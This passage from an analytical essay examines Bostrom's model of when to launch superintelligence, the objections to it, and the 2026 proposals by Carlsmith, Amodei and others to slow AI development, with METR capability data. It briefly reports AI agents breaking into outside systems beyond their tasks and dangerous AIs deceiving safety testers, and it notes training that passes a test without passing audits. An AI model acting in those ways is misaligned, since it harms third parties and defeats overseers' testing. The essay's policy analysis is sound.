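In the now-or-never case, the highest risk worth taking falls from 97% to 44% if each year counts for 3% less than the year before. With this discounting, 1,400 expected years are worth only about 33 years today, while the 40 years people already have are worth 18. Discounting has much less effect on the best date if safety progress is brisk, because the wait is short.

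The best launch date is earlier if life afterwards would be better, but only up to a point. If risk falls 20% a year and the discount rate is 3%, the best wait is 5.6 years when life afterwards is twice as good and 4.4 years when it is ten times as good. The wait never drops below 4.2 years, however good life would be, because people would also have more to lose from a failed launch.

The effect of discounting also depends on how much better life would be after the launch. If life would be no better, people who discount more heavily should wait longer, because centuries of extra life are worth less to them. If it would be twice as good, they should wait less, because they are impatient for the improvement to start. When the risk falls by 10% a year, raising the discount rate from zero to 5% lengthens the wait from 9.4 years to 12.5 if life would be no better, and shortens it from 9.2 years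 to 5.7 if life would be twice as good.

To account for caution about risk, Bostrom assumes that the value of a life rises with the 0.74th power of its length, after adjusting for quality and discounting. Doubling this adjusted length then makes a life only 67% more valuable. Someone with this preference would risk their life for a chance to double its adjusted length only if the chance of winning was above about 60%. Bostrom took the 0.74 figure from health economics, where typical estimates run from 0.65 to 0.85. Those studies concern lives of ordinary length, and nobody knows whether people would feel the same about a thousand extra years.

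Even when the model includes caution, people should accept a high risk of extinction if safety work is slow. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, they should launch when it reaches about 21%. If it falls by only 1% a year, they should launch at 48%. Bostrom points out that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, in which case people could accept a still higher chance of misalignment.

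### Why he recommends speed first and a short pause later

So far the model has assumed that the risk falls at a steady rate. Bostrom expects it to fall fastest between the arrival of AGI and its full deployment, when researchers can study the real system and use it in their work. They would solve the easiest problems first, so the fast progress wouldn't last.

In Bostrom's illustration, the risk falls at 70% a year for the first 0.3 years after AGI exists, at 25% for the next year, at 5% or 10% for five more years, and at 2% after that. The risk would fall by 48% in the first 1.3 years. The same reduction would take nearly 13 years at 5% a year, a plausible rate before AGI exists.

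A short pause at this stage is therefore very valuable. Suppose that AGI is five years away and the risk falls by 5% a year until then. When the model includes discounting, better lives and caution, the best pause is about nine months if the risk is 20% today, 1.3 years if it is 50% and five years if it is 95%. If AGI is 20 years away and the risk falls by 10% a year until then, the best pause is never longer than 3.6 months.

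Many of the best pauses in the paper last exactly 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years, the points at which Bostrom assumed progress would slow down. So the model gives a good reason to pause while researchers are learning quickly, but the lengths of the pauses come largely from his guesses about how long the fast learning would last.

Bostrom also considers what people should do if they could bring AGI forward. In the example with a 50% starting risk and AGI five years away, they should bring it forward by the full five years, then pause for 1.3 years. The table shows the risk at launch under four plans.

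| When AGI arrives | Launch at once | Pause for 1.3 years |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 50% | 26% |
| After five years of safety work | 39% | 20% |

The slower plan with a pause is the safest, but more people die before it is complete. At Bostrom's death rate, about 72 in 100 of today's people would live to benefit from the fast plan with a pause, and 68 in 100 from the slow one. At the real death rate of 0.75% a year, about 73 would benefit from the fast plan and 76 from the slow one, so the slow plan is better. The case for skipping the five years would then depend on people wanting a much better life sooner.

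This conclusion also depends on the pause actually happening. If people rush to AGI and competition forces them to launch immediately, they face a 50% risk, the worst result in the table. Bostrom thinks the leading developer is only a few months ahead, and he lists many ways a government pause could fail. He expects company leaders and politicians to have more control over a pause than over the arrival of AGI, which depends on technical difficulty and competition for investment. But the same competition could make it hard to stop at the last moment.

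The calculation also assumes that the burst of safety progress is just as large whether researchers have had five years to prepare for it or none, and that hurrying doesn't make developers less careful. If either assumption is wrong, the fast plan is more dangerous than the calculation implies.

Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He doesn't want the pause to last long, partly because the world may become more dangerous once AI systems are nearly general, for example through new biological weapons or a major war. If AGI already existed with an 80% risk, doubling the death rate would shorten the best pause from 6.3 years to 2.6.

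### How safety tests change the decision

A fixed date is a poor plan if people can learn more while they wait. In another version of the model, the risk from the first AGI is unknown. It is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, which averages 50%. Researchers test the system each time their work has reduced the risk by another fifth, and the chance that it fails equals its current risk.

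These tests are weak. Suppose people think the current risk is equally likely to be 16% or 64%. A system with a 16% risk would pass 84% of the time, and one with a 64% risk would pass 36% of the time. After a pass, people should be 70% confident that the risk is 16%, so they would still want more evidence.

Testing can make the average launch earlier or later. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, with AGI five years away, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.5 to 3.0 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another, where AGI already exists, testing shortens the pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the risk from 15.4% to 16.9%, because people wait less time to launch systems that keep passing. Testing improves the expected result in every scenario, but by at most 3.6%.

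Bostrom acknowledges that the benefit would disappear if developers launched regardless of the test results. It would also disappear if dangerous AIs could deceive the testers, because the model assumes that more dangerous systems fail tests more often.

### Old and young people want different dates

People have an average of 40 years left, but the best launch date varies greatly with how long each person has left. In the main example, someone with five years left should want to launch in about three months, at a risk of 47%, while someone with ten years left should want to wait about two years.

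A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has a risk of death of only 0.07% a year, as low as it would be after a successful launch. Unless life would also become better, they gain nothing from launching this year, so any risk of catastrophe is too much. They would want a superintelligence eventually, but they could wait decades for a safe one.

Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst-off favours an earlier date. People who are old, sick, poor or miserable have less to lose from a gamble, and the old and sick can't wait for better odds. Poor countries have younger populations, but he thinks their people still have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries. He doesn't estimate how far this priority would move the date. As an illustration, giving all the weight to people with ten years left cuts the wait in the main example from 7.3 years to about two.

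The result depends on who counts as worst-off. The old have the strongest claim if the worst-off are those with the fewest years left, but the young do if the worst-off are those who have lived the fewest years so far. Bostrom rejects the second standard. In his example, two people aged 10 and 20 will both die at 30 unless they get a treatment that would let them live to 50, and there is only one dose. He thinks it implausible that the 10-year-old has a stronger claim merely because they have lived less. He finds it more reasonable to compare total lifespans, which makes the two claims equal.

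Some people think that a life is complete at about 70 and that further years add little. On this view, the best date would be much later, because a failed launch would take a great deal from the young and a successful one would give the old little beyond a better quality of life. Bostrom suspects that people hold this view because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which he expects superintelligence to cure. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would have given up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people value their lives, but it can't show that they would want another thousand years.

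### Leaving out future generations

Most of the criticism has been about Bostrom's choice to count only the interests of people alive today. In the LessWrong discussion, Oliver Habryka argued that any earlier generation could have used the same reasoning to gamble humanity's future on a tiny chance of living for ever. The model would not favor the gamble if the chance of success were below about 3%, since trying would then have lowered that generation's own life expectancy. But Habryka's objection does apply when the chance is higher, because the model gives no weight to the loss of later generations.

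Bostrom answered that his earlier papers had already worked out the impersonal view, and that it is even further from how governments behave, since governments spend far more on their present citizens than on people who might exist in thousands of years. Habryka agreed that governments don't weigh future people equally, but said this was very different from not minding if humanity ended. He thought almost any politician would be horrified if everyone became infertile, even if people already alive led happy lives.

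Even a modest concern for future generations makes the best wait much longer. The reader who found the misprint assumed that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for their descendants' sake. With a 20% starting risk that falls by 10% a year, the best wait grows from eight months to 11 years. In the main example, the same assumption roughly doubles the wait, from 7.3 years to 15, and cuts the chance of extinction from 9.8% to 1.7%. People would still expect to live for more than 950 years.

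So the short waits are best only for people who put almost no value on humanity's survival beyond their own lives. It's unclear how many people feel that way. Schubert and colleagues found that people asked in the simplest way didn't consider extinction uniquely bad, but such people might still give up a tenth of a very long life to prevent it.

### Children, consent and the wish for the world to go on

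The AI researcher Jan Kulveit complained on LessWrong that the model leaves out what ordinary people want, such as happy lives for their children and a world that doesn't end. A defender of the person-affecting view could include these wishes, because the people who have them are alive now.

In the paper, Bostrom thinks that people's concerns for their relatives roughly cancel out, since a grandmother might want to delay the launch for her grandchildren's sake while they might want to hurry it for hers. That may be true of relatives who are alive today, but it can't be true of the wish for humanity to continue, because future generations aren't growing old and waiting for a cure. In his reply to Kulveit, Bostrom said that this wish belonged in an analysis of how to minimise existential risk, which he had set aside and might never do.

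The mathematical statistician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, was much angrier. Bostrom had influenced Häggström's views on AI as much as almost anyone, but Häggström called the case for acceleration "abhorrent". He described the stated limits of Bostrom's paper as a "deniability clause", which would let Bostrom disown any reckless policy that people drew from it. Häggström thought a researcher is responsible for what he chooses to publish first. He feared that politicians and executives, especially Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, would take the results literally.

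Bostrom's warnings are clear enough for a careful reader, but he also states in the paper's conclusion, without qualification, that surgery is the appropriate analogy for developing superintelligence. Kulveit predicted that people would quote the paper as general support for acceleration. Bostrom agreed that this was plausible and said the same was true of much of his other work.

Häggström also objects that the paper doesn't mention consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone launches a superintelligence. He expects that most people would refuse even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. That is a guess, and the answers might depend on age and health. Häggström mentions cases in which the model favours an immediate launch at a 95% risk, but these occur only when safety work achieves almost nothing and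 nobody discounts the future. With the same risk, no safety progress and a 3% discount rate, the best choice in the model is never to launch.

Kulveit made a similar complaint about consent. Bostrom replied that a patient makes the final decision about surgery but can still benefit from someone else's analysis of the risks. He was examining what different choices would do for people, regardless of who should make them. He also expected that the real decision would probably not come from an ideal or fully legitimate process.

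This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it exposes a weakness in the analogy. A heart patient who agrees to an operation risks only their own life, whereas an 85-year-old who votes for an early launch also risks the life of the 20-year-old who voted against it. A referendum would settle who decides, but the losing side would still have to accept either the risk of an early launch or the wait for a later one.

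### How quickly superintelligence would end ageing

The model assumes that death rates fall as soon as the launch succeeds. But clinical trials and slow distribution could delay the cures, as Bostrom expects they would with AI systems just short of AGI.

A delay between the launch and the arrival of cures would hardly change the best launch date. With a ten-year delay, the best wait before launch in the main example would be only about two weeks longer.

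The 1,400-year figure also matters less than it seems to. One LessWrong reader objected that it was arbitrary, and that using a million or a billion years instead would mean people should launch at once in almost every case. Bostrom agreed that the figure was somewhat arbitrary, but pointed to his later models, where discounting and caution prevent that result. The result doesn't follow even in the basic model. In the main example, raising the figure to a million years would shorten the wait by only about seven weeks, because a failed launch would also deprive people of a million years.

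The best wait is longer if superintelligence would add far fewer years to people's lives. If it extended their remaining lives from 40 years to only 60, the best wait would be 12 years, and they should launch at a risk of 3.4%. People who expect cures for some diseases but no end to ageing therefore have a reason to wait longer.

The average also hides whether some people are excluded from the benefits. If only half the population got the 1,400 years, the best wait would barely change, even though the other half would take the risk and gain nothing.

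Medicine could also improve without superintelligence. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that age-related decline will drop by 90% within five years. They could then wait 50 years for a much safer launch and be no more likely to die first than they would be in a ten-year wait today. In one of his scenarios, AGI already exists and launching it immediately would carry an 80% risk of catastrophe. If death rates fell immediately to the level he expects after a successful launch, the best pause would grow from 6.3 years to 18, or to 34 if people discounted the future at 1.5% instead of 3%.

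Some readers thought Bostrom should have estimated how likely such a breakthrough is, since it could change the answer so much. He replied that progress against ageing had been slow so far, though AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. He saw this as another reason for any pause to come as late as possible, but he gave no probability of a breakthrough.

In the model, death is also the worst possible outcome. Several readers feared that the people who controlled a superintelligence might keep everyone else in permanent servitude. If failures could be worse than death, people should wait longer and launch when the risk is lower.

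### When nobody knows the rate of safety progress

All of these dates depend on *r*, the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. Bostrom's values for *r* are illustrative, and attempts to measure safety progress are only beginning. His model of safety tests allows for uncertainty about how dangerous the first AGI is, but not about how quickly people can make it safer. He advised readers not to fixate on the specific numbers.

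Even so, the basic model favours some delay when the starting risk is high and nobody knows how fast it will fall. Suppose that the risk is 50% today and people plan to wait 7.3 years because they expect it to fall by 20% a year. Launching at once would give them a life expectancy of 700 years. Waiting gives them 1,059 years if they are right about the rate, but 631 if the risk falls by only 1% a year. Someone who thinks both rates equally likely should wait, which gives 845 years on average. The 7.3-year wait is worse than launching at once only if safety work removes less than about 2.8% of the risk each year.

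## Calls to slow down in 2026, and what extra time can buy

In 2026, people inside the AI companies began asking to slow down, although nobody had measured *r*, the rate of safety progress that determines Bostrom's best dates. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic, published a long analysis of restraint in March. In July, 1,386 employees of AI companies asked for the means to slow AI down. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown.

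### How much safety a year has to buy

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) speaks for himself and not for his employer. He starts from the point that making AI safe takes time, and humanity may need more time than it has. He thinks that people who accept this but still rule out slowing down are in effect planning for everyone to die if it does need more time.

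Carlsmith first supposes ideal conditions, in which all developers can stop and restart together and waiting has no side effects. About 0.75% of people die each year, and he puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at 0.1% a year, rounding up an estimate by Ord. He calculates that a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage points, even assuming that a safe superintelligence would remove both dangers. The low end applies to people who care mainly about humanity's survival, and the high end to people who also count ordinary deaths. He thinks safety research could easily achieve this yearly reduction for several years, though perhaps not for decades.

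That is a judgement, and it gets harder to defend as the risk shrinks, because each further year of research then removes less of it, as in Binder's model. Carlsmith therefore disagrees with campaigners who would hold AI back until they had near-proof that it was safe. Once the remaining risk is 1%, another year has to remove about a tenth of it to offset the background existential risk, and about 84% of it if ordinary deaths also count.

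He still favours longer waits than Bostrom does. He gives great weight to future generations, and he thinks Bostrom's death rate of 2.5% a year is much too high. His best guess is that a wise and well-coordinated civilisation would delay superintelligence by several years.

Carlsmith's main proposed use for the extra time is alignment research, much of it done by AIs, because human researchers are scarce and slow. Yudkowsky and Soares would rather use it to make people more intelligent. Carlsmith expects this to take more than a decade, partly because the enhanced people would still think at biological speed. Copying human brains into computers would remove that limit, but by an estimate he cites, fewer than 500 people work directly on doing this. So a delay of a few years is useful mainly for research on real AI systems, and the rules for a slowdown have to leave researchers enough computing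 power and good enough models to do it.

### Whether rivals would wait

Carlsmith argues that the AI race may be closer to a "stag hunt", a game in which each side wants to cooperate as long as the other will. People often describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In Carlsmith's example of a stag hunt, the risk of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if a rival does, and 10% if both take their time.

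Suppose your country values a world it leads at 1, a world its rival leads at 0.5, a shared world at 0.75 and extinction at 0. If both race, each has an even chance of finishing first. The table shows the expected value of each choice to your country.

| | The rival waits | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| You wait | 0.68 | 0.20 |
| You race | 0.50 | 0.35 |

Each country does best to wait if its rival waits and to race if its rival races. Each side's expectations about the other can therefore decide the outcome, and a government that announces that its rival is bound to cheat may cause it to do so. But the best choice also depends on how much the two countries fear each other. If a country thinks a world led by its rival is as bad as extinction, and values a shared world at 0.5, waiting together is worth 0.45 to it and racing alone is worth 0.5. It should then race whatever its rival does,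 which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma again.

An agreement also has to last long enough to be useful. Inspectors can find large data centres, but they can't easily find a few people working on better algorithms. Carlsmith cites a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up with a leader who had stopped in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth would take about four and a half years. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated in 2025, the first project would need only about 15 months and the second about two and a half years. A slowdown would probably lengthen these times, because researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Carlsmith thinks a large coalition that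 controlled chips could be fairly confident of a few safe years, but doubts it could get decades.

Allowing development to resume would also risk leaking companies' methods abroad. A national regulator can examine a company's evidence that its next model is safe without telling competitors how the model works, but an international regulator would employ people from rival countries. If an American company showed them its methods, the US government would expect those methods to reach China, where any secret project could use them at once. The countries could avoid this by permitting no development, but then they would have no agreed way to end the delay.

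### Amodei's change of mind

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the employees' statement of July, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools to slow everyone down together, which nobody has yet. It doesn't ask anybody to slow down yet. The signatories wrote that the leading companies think they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then improve faster than people can understand or control it. Every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

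The statement is good evidence that senior people at competing companies share the worry, but weaker evidence that they would accept an actual slowdown, because a company gives up very little by supporting research into ways to slow down. One signatory, Meta AI's Shengjia Zhao, warned that the effort would work only if it was international and that a bad version could make things worse.

Two months later, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and called on the companies to improve their models more slowly. He still thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when the open letter asked for one, because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models of that year couldn't act coherently in the world and weren't capable of much deception or hacking. Studying alignment on them, he wrote, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting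 on bacteria. Today's models can do these things, so researchers can learn a great deal from them about how training goes wrong.

This is close to Nora Belrose's complaint, in the 2023 debate, about work on weak models, and to Bostrom's reason for saying a pause should come late. It also raises a difficulty for Amodei. If better models always make better research subjects, people could use the same argument next year to put off slowing down again. He gives two reasons for acting now. First, AI has advanced much faster since about the summer because AI systems are helping to build their successors (recursive self-improvement). Second, a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked targets that had nothing to do with their task, in one of several incidents this year in which AI agents broke into outside systems. Little harm resulted, but Amodei feared that within six to twelve months an equally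 misaligned group with greater abilities could take over the entire internet, perhaps causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

He believes that spending one or two extra years on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He gives no figures for the risk or for how far it would fall. The extra years would also give the public more time to decide how to use the technology.

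Amodei knows that people can die because a cure comes too late. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he expects AI to be able to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Even so, a small reduction in risk would justify a year's delay. At the death rate used earlier, the delay breaks even if it lowers a 20% chance of catastrophe by 0.6 percentage points.

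His plan has three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators employee-level access to check whether the company was keeping its safety promises. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, with help from their governments where competition law stood in the way. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others.

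In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) calls a complete halt "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and because he thinks it is possible to build AI safely. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's (2026) LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, suggested how this could be consistent with serious worry. By the commenter's account, Amodei has repeatedly put the chance of disaster at 15–25%. If things had an 80% chance of going well with Anthropic in the race but only 60% without it, Anthropic would make the world more dangerous by stopping alone. That reasoning is sound if the numbers are right, but no company will stop if the head of each one believes that the others are less careful.

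### What Anthropic has delayed

In the November essay, Amodei announced two measures that affect timing. One was a delay of at least six weeks, from November to January, in pretraining Anthropic's next model. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large amount of data. The company had decided that its next generation of models needed better alignment and better protection against theft than it could then provide. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones.

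The other measure is Anthropic's 14-day wait between training a model that "advances the frontier" and using it in research to make later models more capable, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. The company describes this as an experiment. Amodei would like the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, to prevent AIs from rapidly designing one successor after another without humans understanding the results.

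Eli Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, estimated how long these measures would delay the arrival of both an AI that fully automates AI research and an AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives these median results from the group's model.

| Waiting period for each new model | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automated white-collar work |
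|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

The six-week pretraining delay does much less, pushing back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days in the model, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, whereas a waiting period applies again with each new model. The estimates for the longer period assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement, which Lifland calls generous. All of these estimates are very uncertain.

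Delaying the Singularity by two or three days would, by itself, do almost nothing for safety. But Anthropic delayed the run to do particular work before training a particular model, and it gained the full six weeks for that work. Thieves who stole a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, could run it without any of the company's safeguards. Six weeks spent improving security could therefore matter even if the Singularity came no later.

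Outsiders can't yet tell how much was done in those weeks. Archimedes, another commenter under StanislavKrym's post, asked whether Anthropic had finished one round of pretraining and moved its computers to the next stage of work, as it might have done anyway. Someone else replied that an employee would probably expose a false claim made so publicly. The embedded evaluators could settle this if Anthropic lets them publish their findings.

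### The reply that a year or two is far too little

Lifland welcomed the essay as a step in the right direction but thought it fell well short. Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small", and he says little about international coordination. The AI Futures Project thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, even with AIs speeding up the safety research. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so an international agreement is probably necessary.

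A calculation shows how much the two sides' guesses about safety progress must differ. Suppose the risk of catastrophe starts at 20%, the middle of the range that RogerDearnaley attributes to Amodei, and that 1% counts as very small. Reducing the risk to 1% would take more than 13 years if safety work removed a fifth of the remaining risk each year, and a little over four years if it removed half. To do it in two years, researchers would have to remove about 78% of the remaining risk each year. To do it within a 12-month lead over China, they would have to remove 95% in that year. Bostrom assumed rates that high only for the first few months after AGI exists.

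Amodei claimed in September that one or two years could greatly reduce the risk, but he doesn't say they would be enough to make it very small. A great reduction requires much less progress each year. Halving the risk each year would bring it from 20% to 5% in two years. He also hopes to lengthen the lead by restricting exports of advanced chips. But reaching the very small risk he described in November would require either much faster safety progress than anyone has demonstrated or a longer delay than he has asked for.

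The AI Futures Project would rather pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume research as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down too. If the talks failed after six months and China had not paused during them, the United States would have lost between half and all of the lead that Amodei describes, leaving it less time for precautions near the end.

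The two sides also disagree about what to limit. Amodei wants to block models that reach dangerous levels of ability without matching improvements in safety. The AI Futures Project prefers to cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. Lifland thinks regulators who have to judge whether a model is safe will inevitably make disputed decisions, because no one can assess the risks well at present. A cap avoids that judgement because regulators only have to measure computing power. But it slows careful and careless developers alike, and it would need an exemption for safety experiments, so officials would still have to judge which research qualifies.

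In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) doubts a more basic assumption of Amodei's strategy, that well-run companies can reduce the danger to an acceptable level with moderate caution. Amodei wants Anthropic to lead so that other companies copy its safety practices. Mowshowitz replies that a leading company also draws the others into racing towards superintelligence, and that copying its practices doesn't make up for this if even the best practices are badly inadequate. Amodei accepts that being ahead speeds up the field, and that a company can influence its rivals to some extent without being first.

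### Objections from Goertzel, Washington and Beijing

Other critics object to the people proposing the slowdown and to what they stand to gain. Goertzel (2026), in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"*, agrees that AI carries real risks and that developers are taking too little care. But he thinks sincere worry has become mixed with self-interest and elitism. In his view, people tell themselves flattering stories about their motives, and companies or countries fighting over limited resources easily become grandiose. He rejects the conclusion that the world has to get AGI into the right hands, because he doesn't believe any group can be reliably trusted with it.

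In 2012 Goertzel proposed an "AI nanny" to delay the Singularity until people understood it better, so he doesn't oppose all delay. His suspicion also has some basis, because a company near the front of a race gains if everyone agrees to slow down and keep their present order, and Anthropic went public less than two weeks before the November essay. Amodei could still be right about the danger, since people can profit from a true warning. But this incentive makes his first step more important than his assurances, because outside evaluators can check what a company does without trusting its motives.

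Sam Altman and Elon Musk quickly endorsed the September essay, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind did so more cautiously. According to Goertzel, the White House objected, while critics in Beijing called the essay fearmongering and a "Cold War playbook" presented as safety.

Amodei's proposal helps explain the Chinese charge. He wrote in the September essay that pacing could give companies time for safety work without sacrificing America's lead, and he supports both talks with China and continued limits on its access to chips. To Beijing, this can look like an offer to make second place permanent. In the game described above, a country that values the shared outcome at only 0.5 does better by racing. Export controls may give American companies more time to be careful, but they can also make China less willing to join the agreement that a longer delay requires.

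The two governments have shown some willingness to cooperate, however. In his November essay, Amodei applauds the White House for setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which it announced during a Chinese state visit in September. He also notes that a White House accord on superintelligence recommends steps similar to his embedded evaluators for the whole industry. A hotline is far less than a treaty to slow down, but reporting accidents to each other gives rivals some practice in sharing information, which they would need to trust a larger agreement.

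### How fast capabilities are growing

Amodei's case for acting now depends partly on how fast AI is improving. The best-known measurements of this come from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and now provides embedded evaluators at Anthropic. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's main measure, the "time horizon". Its researchers time skilled people on a large number of tasks, mostly in software, then give the same tasks to an AI and estimate how its chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length at which the AI succeeds half the time. An AI with a horizon of one hour completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour, however long the AI itself works on them.

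In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026, publicly available models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with answers that testers could check. The paper found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, a roughly tenfold increase each year. From 2019 to 2025, they had doubled a little less than twice a year.

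The trend in time horizons is more reliable than any single measurement. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, describes a model whose time horizon was measured in early 2026 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The testers had too few very long tasks and had to guess how long some of them would take people. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated the analysis, allowing for such uncertainty. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a consistent error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way. The trend itself could be wrong if METR had recruited more skilled people for the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test.

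Multiplying task length by the same factor also doesn't always add the same difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take humans 2 minutes were almost as hard for the AIs as tasks that take 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Outside that range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human completion time, so this finding gives little reason to dismiss the recent growth.

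A stronger objection is that test tasks are tidier than real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projections based on METR's measure with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. The projected length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than projected. If Naam is right, AI is further from doing a researcher's whole job than the charts suggest, and people may have more time to prepare even without a slowdown.

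METR also tried to measure the effect on AI research itself in its November assessment of Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. The evaluators saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, so readers can't check much of this. The company said the details could help other developers speed up. The evaluators and Anthropic's researchers were also very unsure how to interpret what they had seen.

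Suppose models would reach a critical level in one year at the present speed. Halving the speed would add a year, the lower end of what Amodei wants. If the estimate that Anthropic has doubled its speed is right, this would only return the company to its pace of 2024 and 2025. Adding two years would mean going at a third of the present speed. If AI would otherwise have kept accelerating, either delay would require a larger cut relative to that faster pace.

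### Whether researchers can make AI safer as quickly

No comparable chart exists for safety. Unlike the tasks a model completes, catastrophes that haven't happened can't be counted, so researchers study smaller kinds of misbehaviour and hope the results apply to larger ones.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) reports some of the more encouraging results. Researchers at Anthropic trained older Claude models in several ways, then tested how they behaved in fictional dilemmas. Training a model to advise people on their ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour on the test to about zero, even though the training was about other people's choices. Training on documents explaining Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why, also helped, as did training on stories about AIs that behaved well. By contrast, training a model directly on cases like those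 in the test improved its score on that test but not on separate audits of its behaviour.

Good behaviour learned in one setting can therefore carry over to a very different one, at least in these models. This supports Amodei's claim that researchers now have something useful to do with extra time, because nobody could have run the experiment on the models of 2023. But a fall to about zero on one test doesn't show how much the risk of catastrophe has fallen. Particular care is needed because direct training failed on the audits, and a company that looked only at the test would have thought it was making rapid progress when it had made little.

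Jack Lindsey, also of Anthropic, was more pessimistic in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a research team's overall judgement, not a measured failure rate. It is compatible with the May results, because "often" leaves room for methods that work, and Kutasov and colleagues also found one that worked only narrowly. The main difference is that the May results show what the best training can do on a chosen test, while Lindsey describes what usually happens.

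The year's incidents are consistent with Lindsey's judgement. Agents from several companies broke into outside systems, some after their makers had put considerable effort into alignment, which shows that current methods leave serious gaps. The incidents don't show whether safety is improving, because their number also depends on how many agents are running, what they can do and how closely people watch them.

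AI may also speed up capability research more than safety research. Developers have made models very good at coding and mathematics through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers and works best when a computer can check them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of METR's less checkable tasks. In one, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the tests useful. In the other, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Much of alignment research needs the same kinds of judgement, such as deciding whether an experiment gives any evidence about a more capable system. But Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on tasks that are hard to score, so the gap may not last.

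As long as AI speeds up capability research more than safety research, the gap is a good argument for pacing. Suppose the critical level was four years away at the old speed of capability research. If AI doubles that speed but makes safety research only one and a half times as fast, the critical level arrives in two years, and researchers have done three years' worth of safety work at the old rate instead of four. If companies slow capability research to its old speed but keep using AI for safety, researchers have four years and do six years' worth of safety work.

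The gain would be smaller if safety researchers needed the newest models, because pacing would also keep those models from them. In this example, they would still do more safety work than without pacing unless they worked less than half as fast. Their findings might also be less relevant. Amodei dismissed the models of 2023 as bacteria, and people who face a superintelligence may say the same about the models of 2026. Slowing down in stages, as Amodei and Carlsmith both suggest, reduces this problem because researchers get a better model to study each time they make the previous one safe enough.

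### Time for laws and institutions

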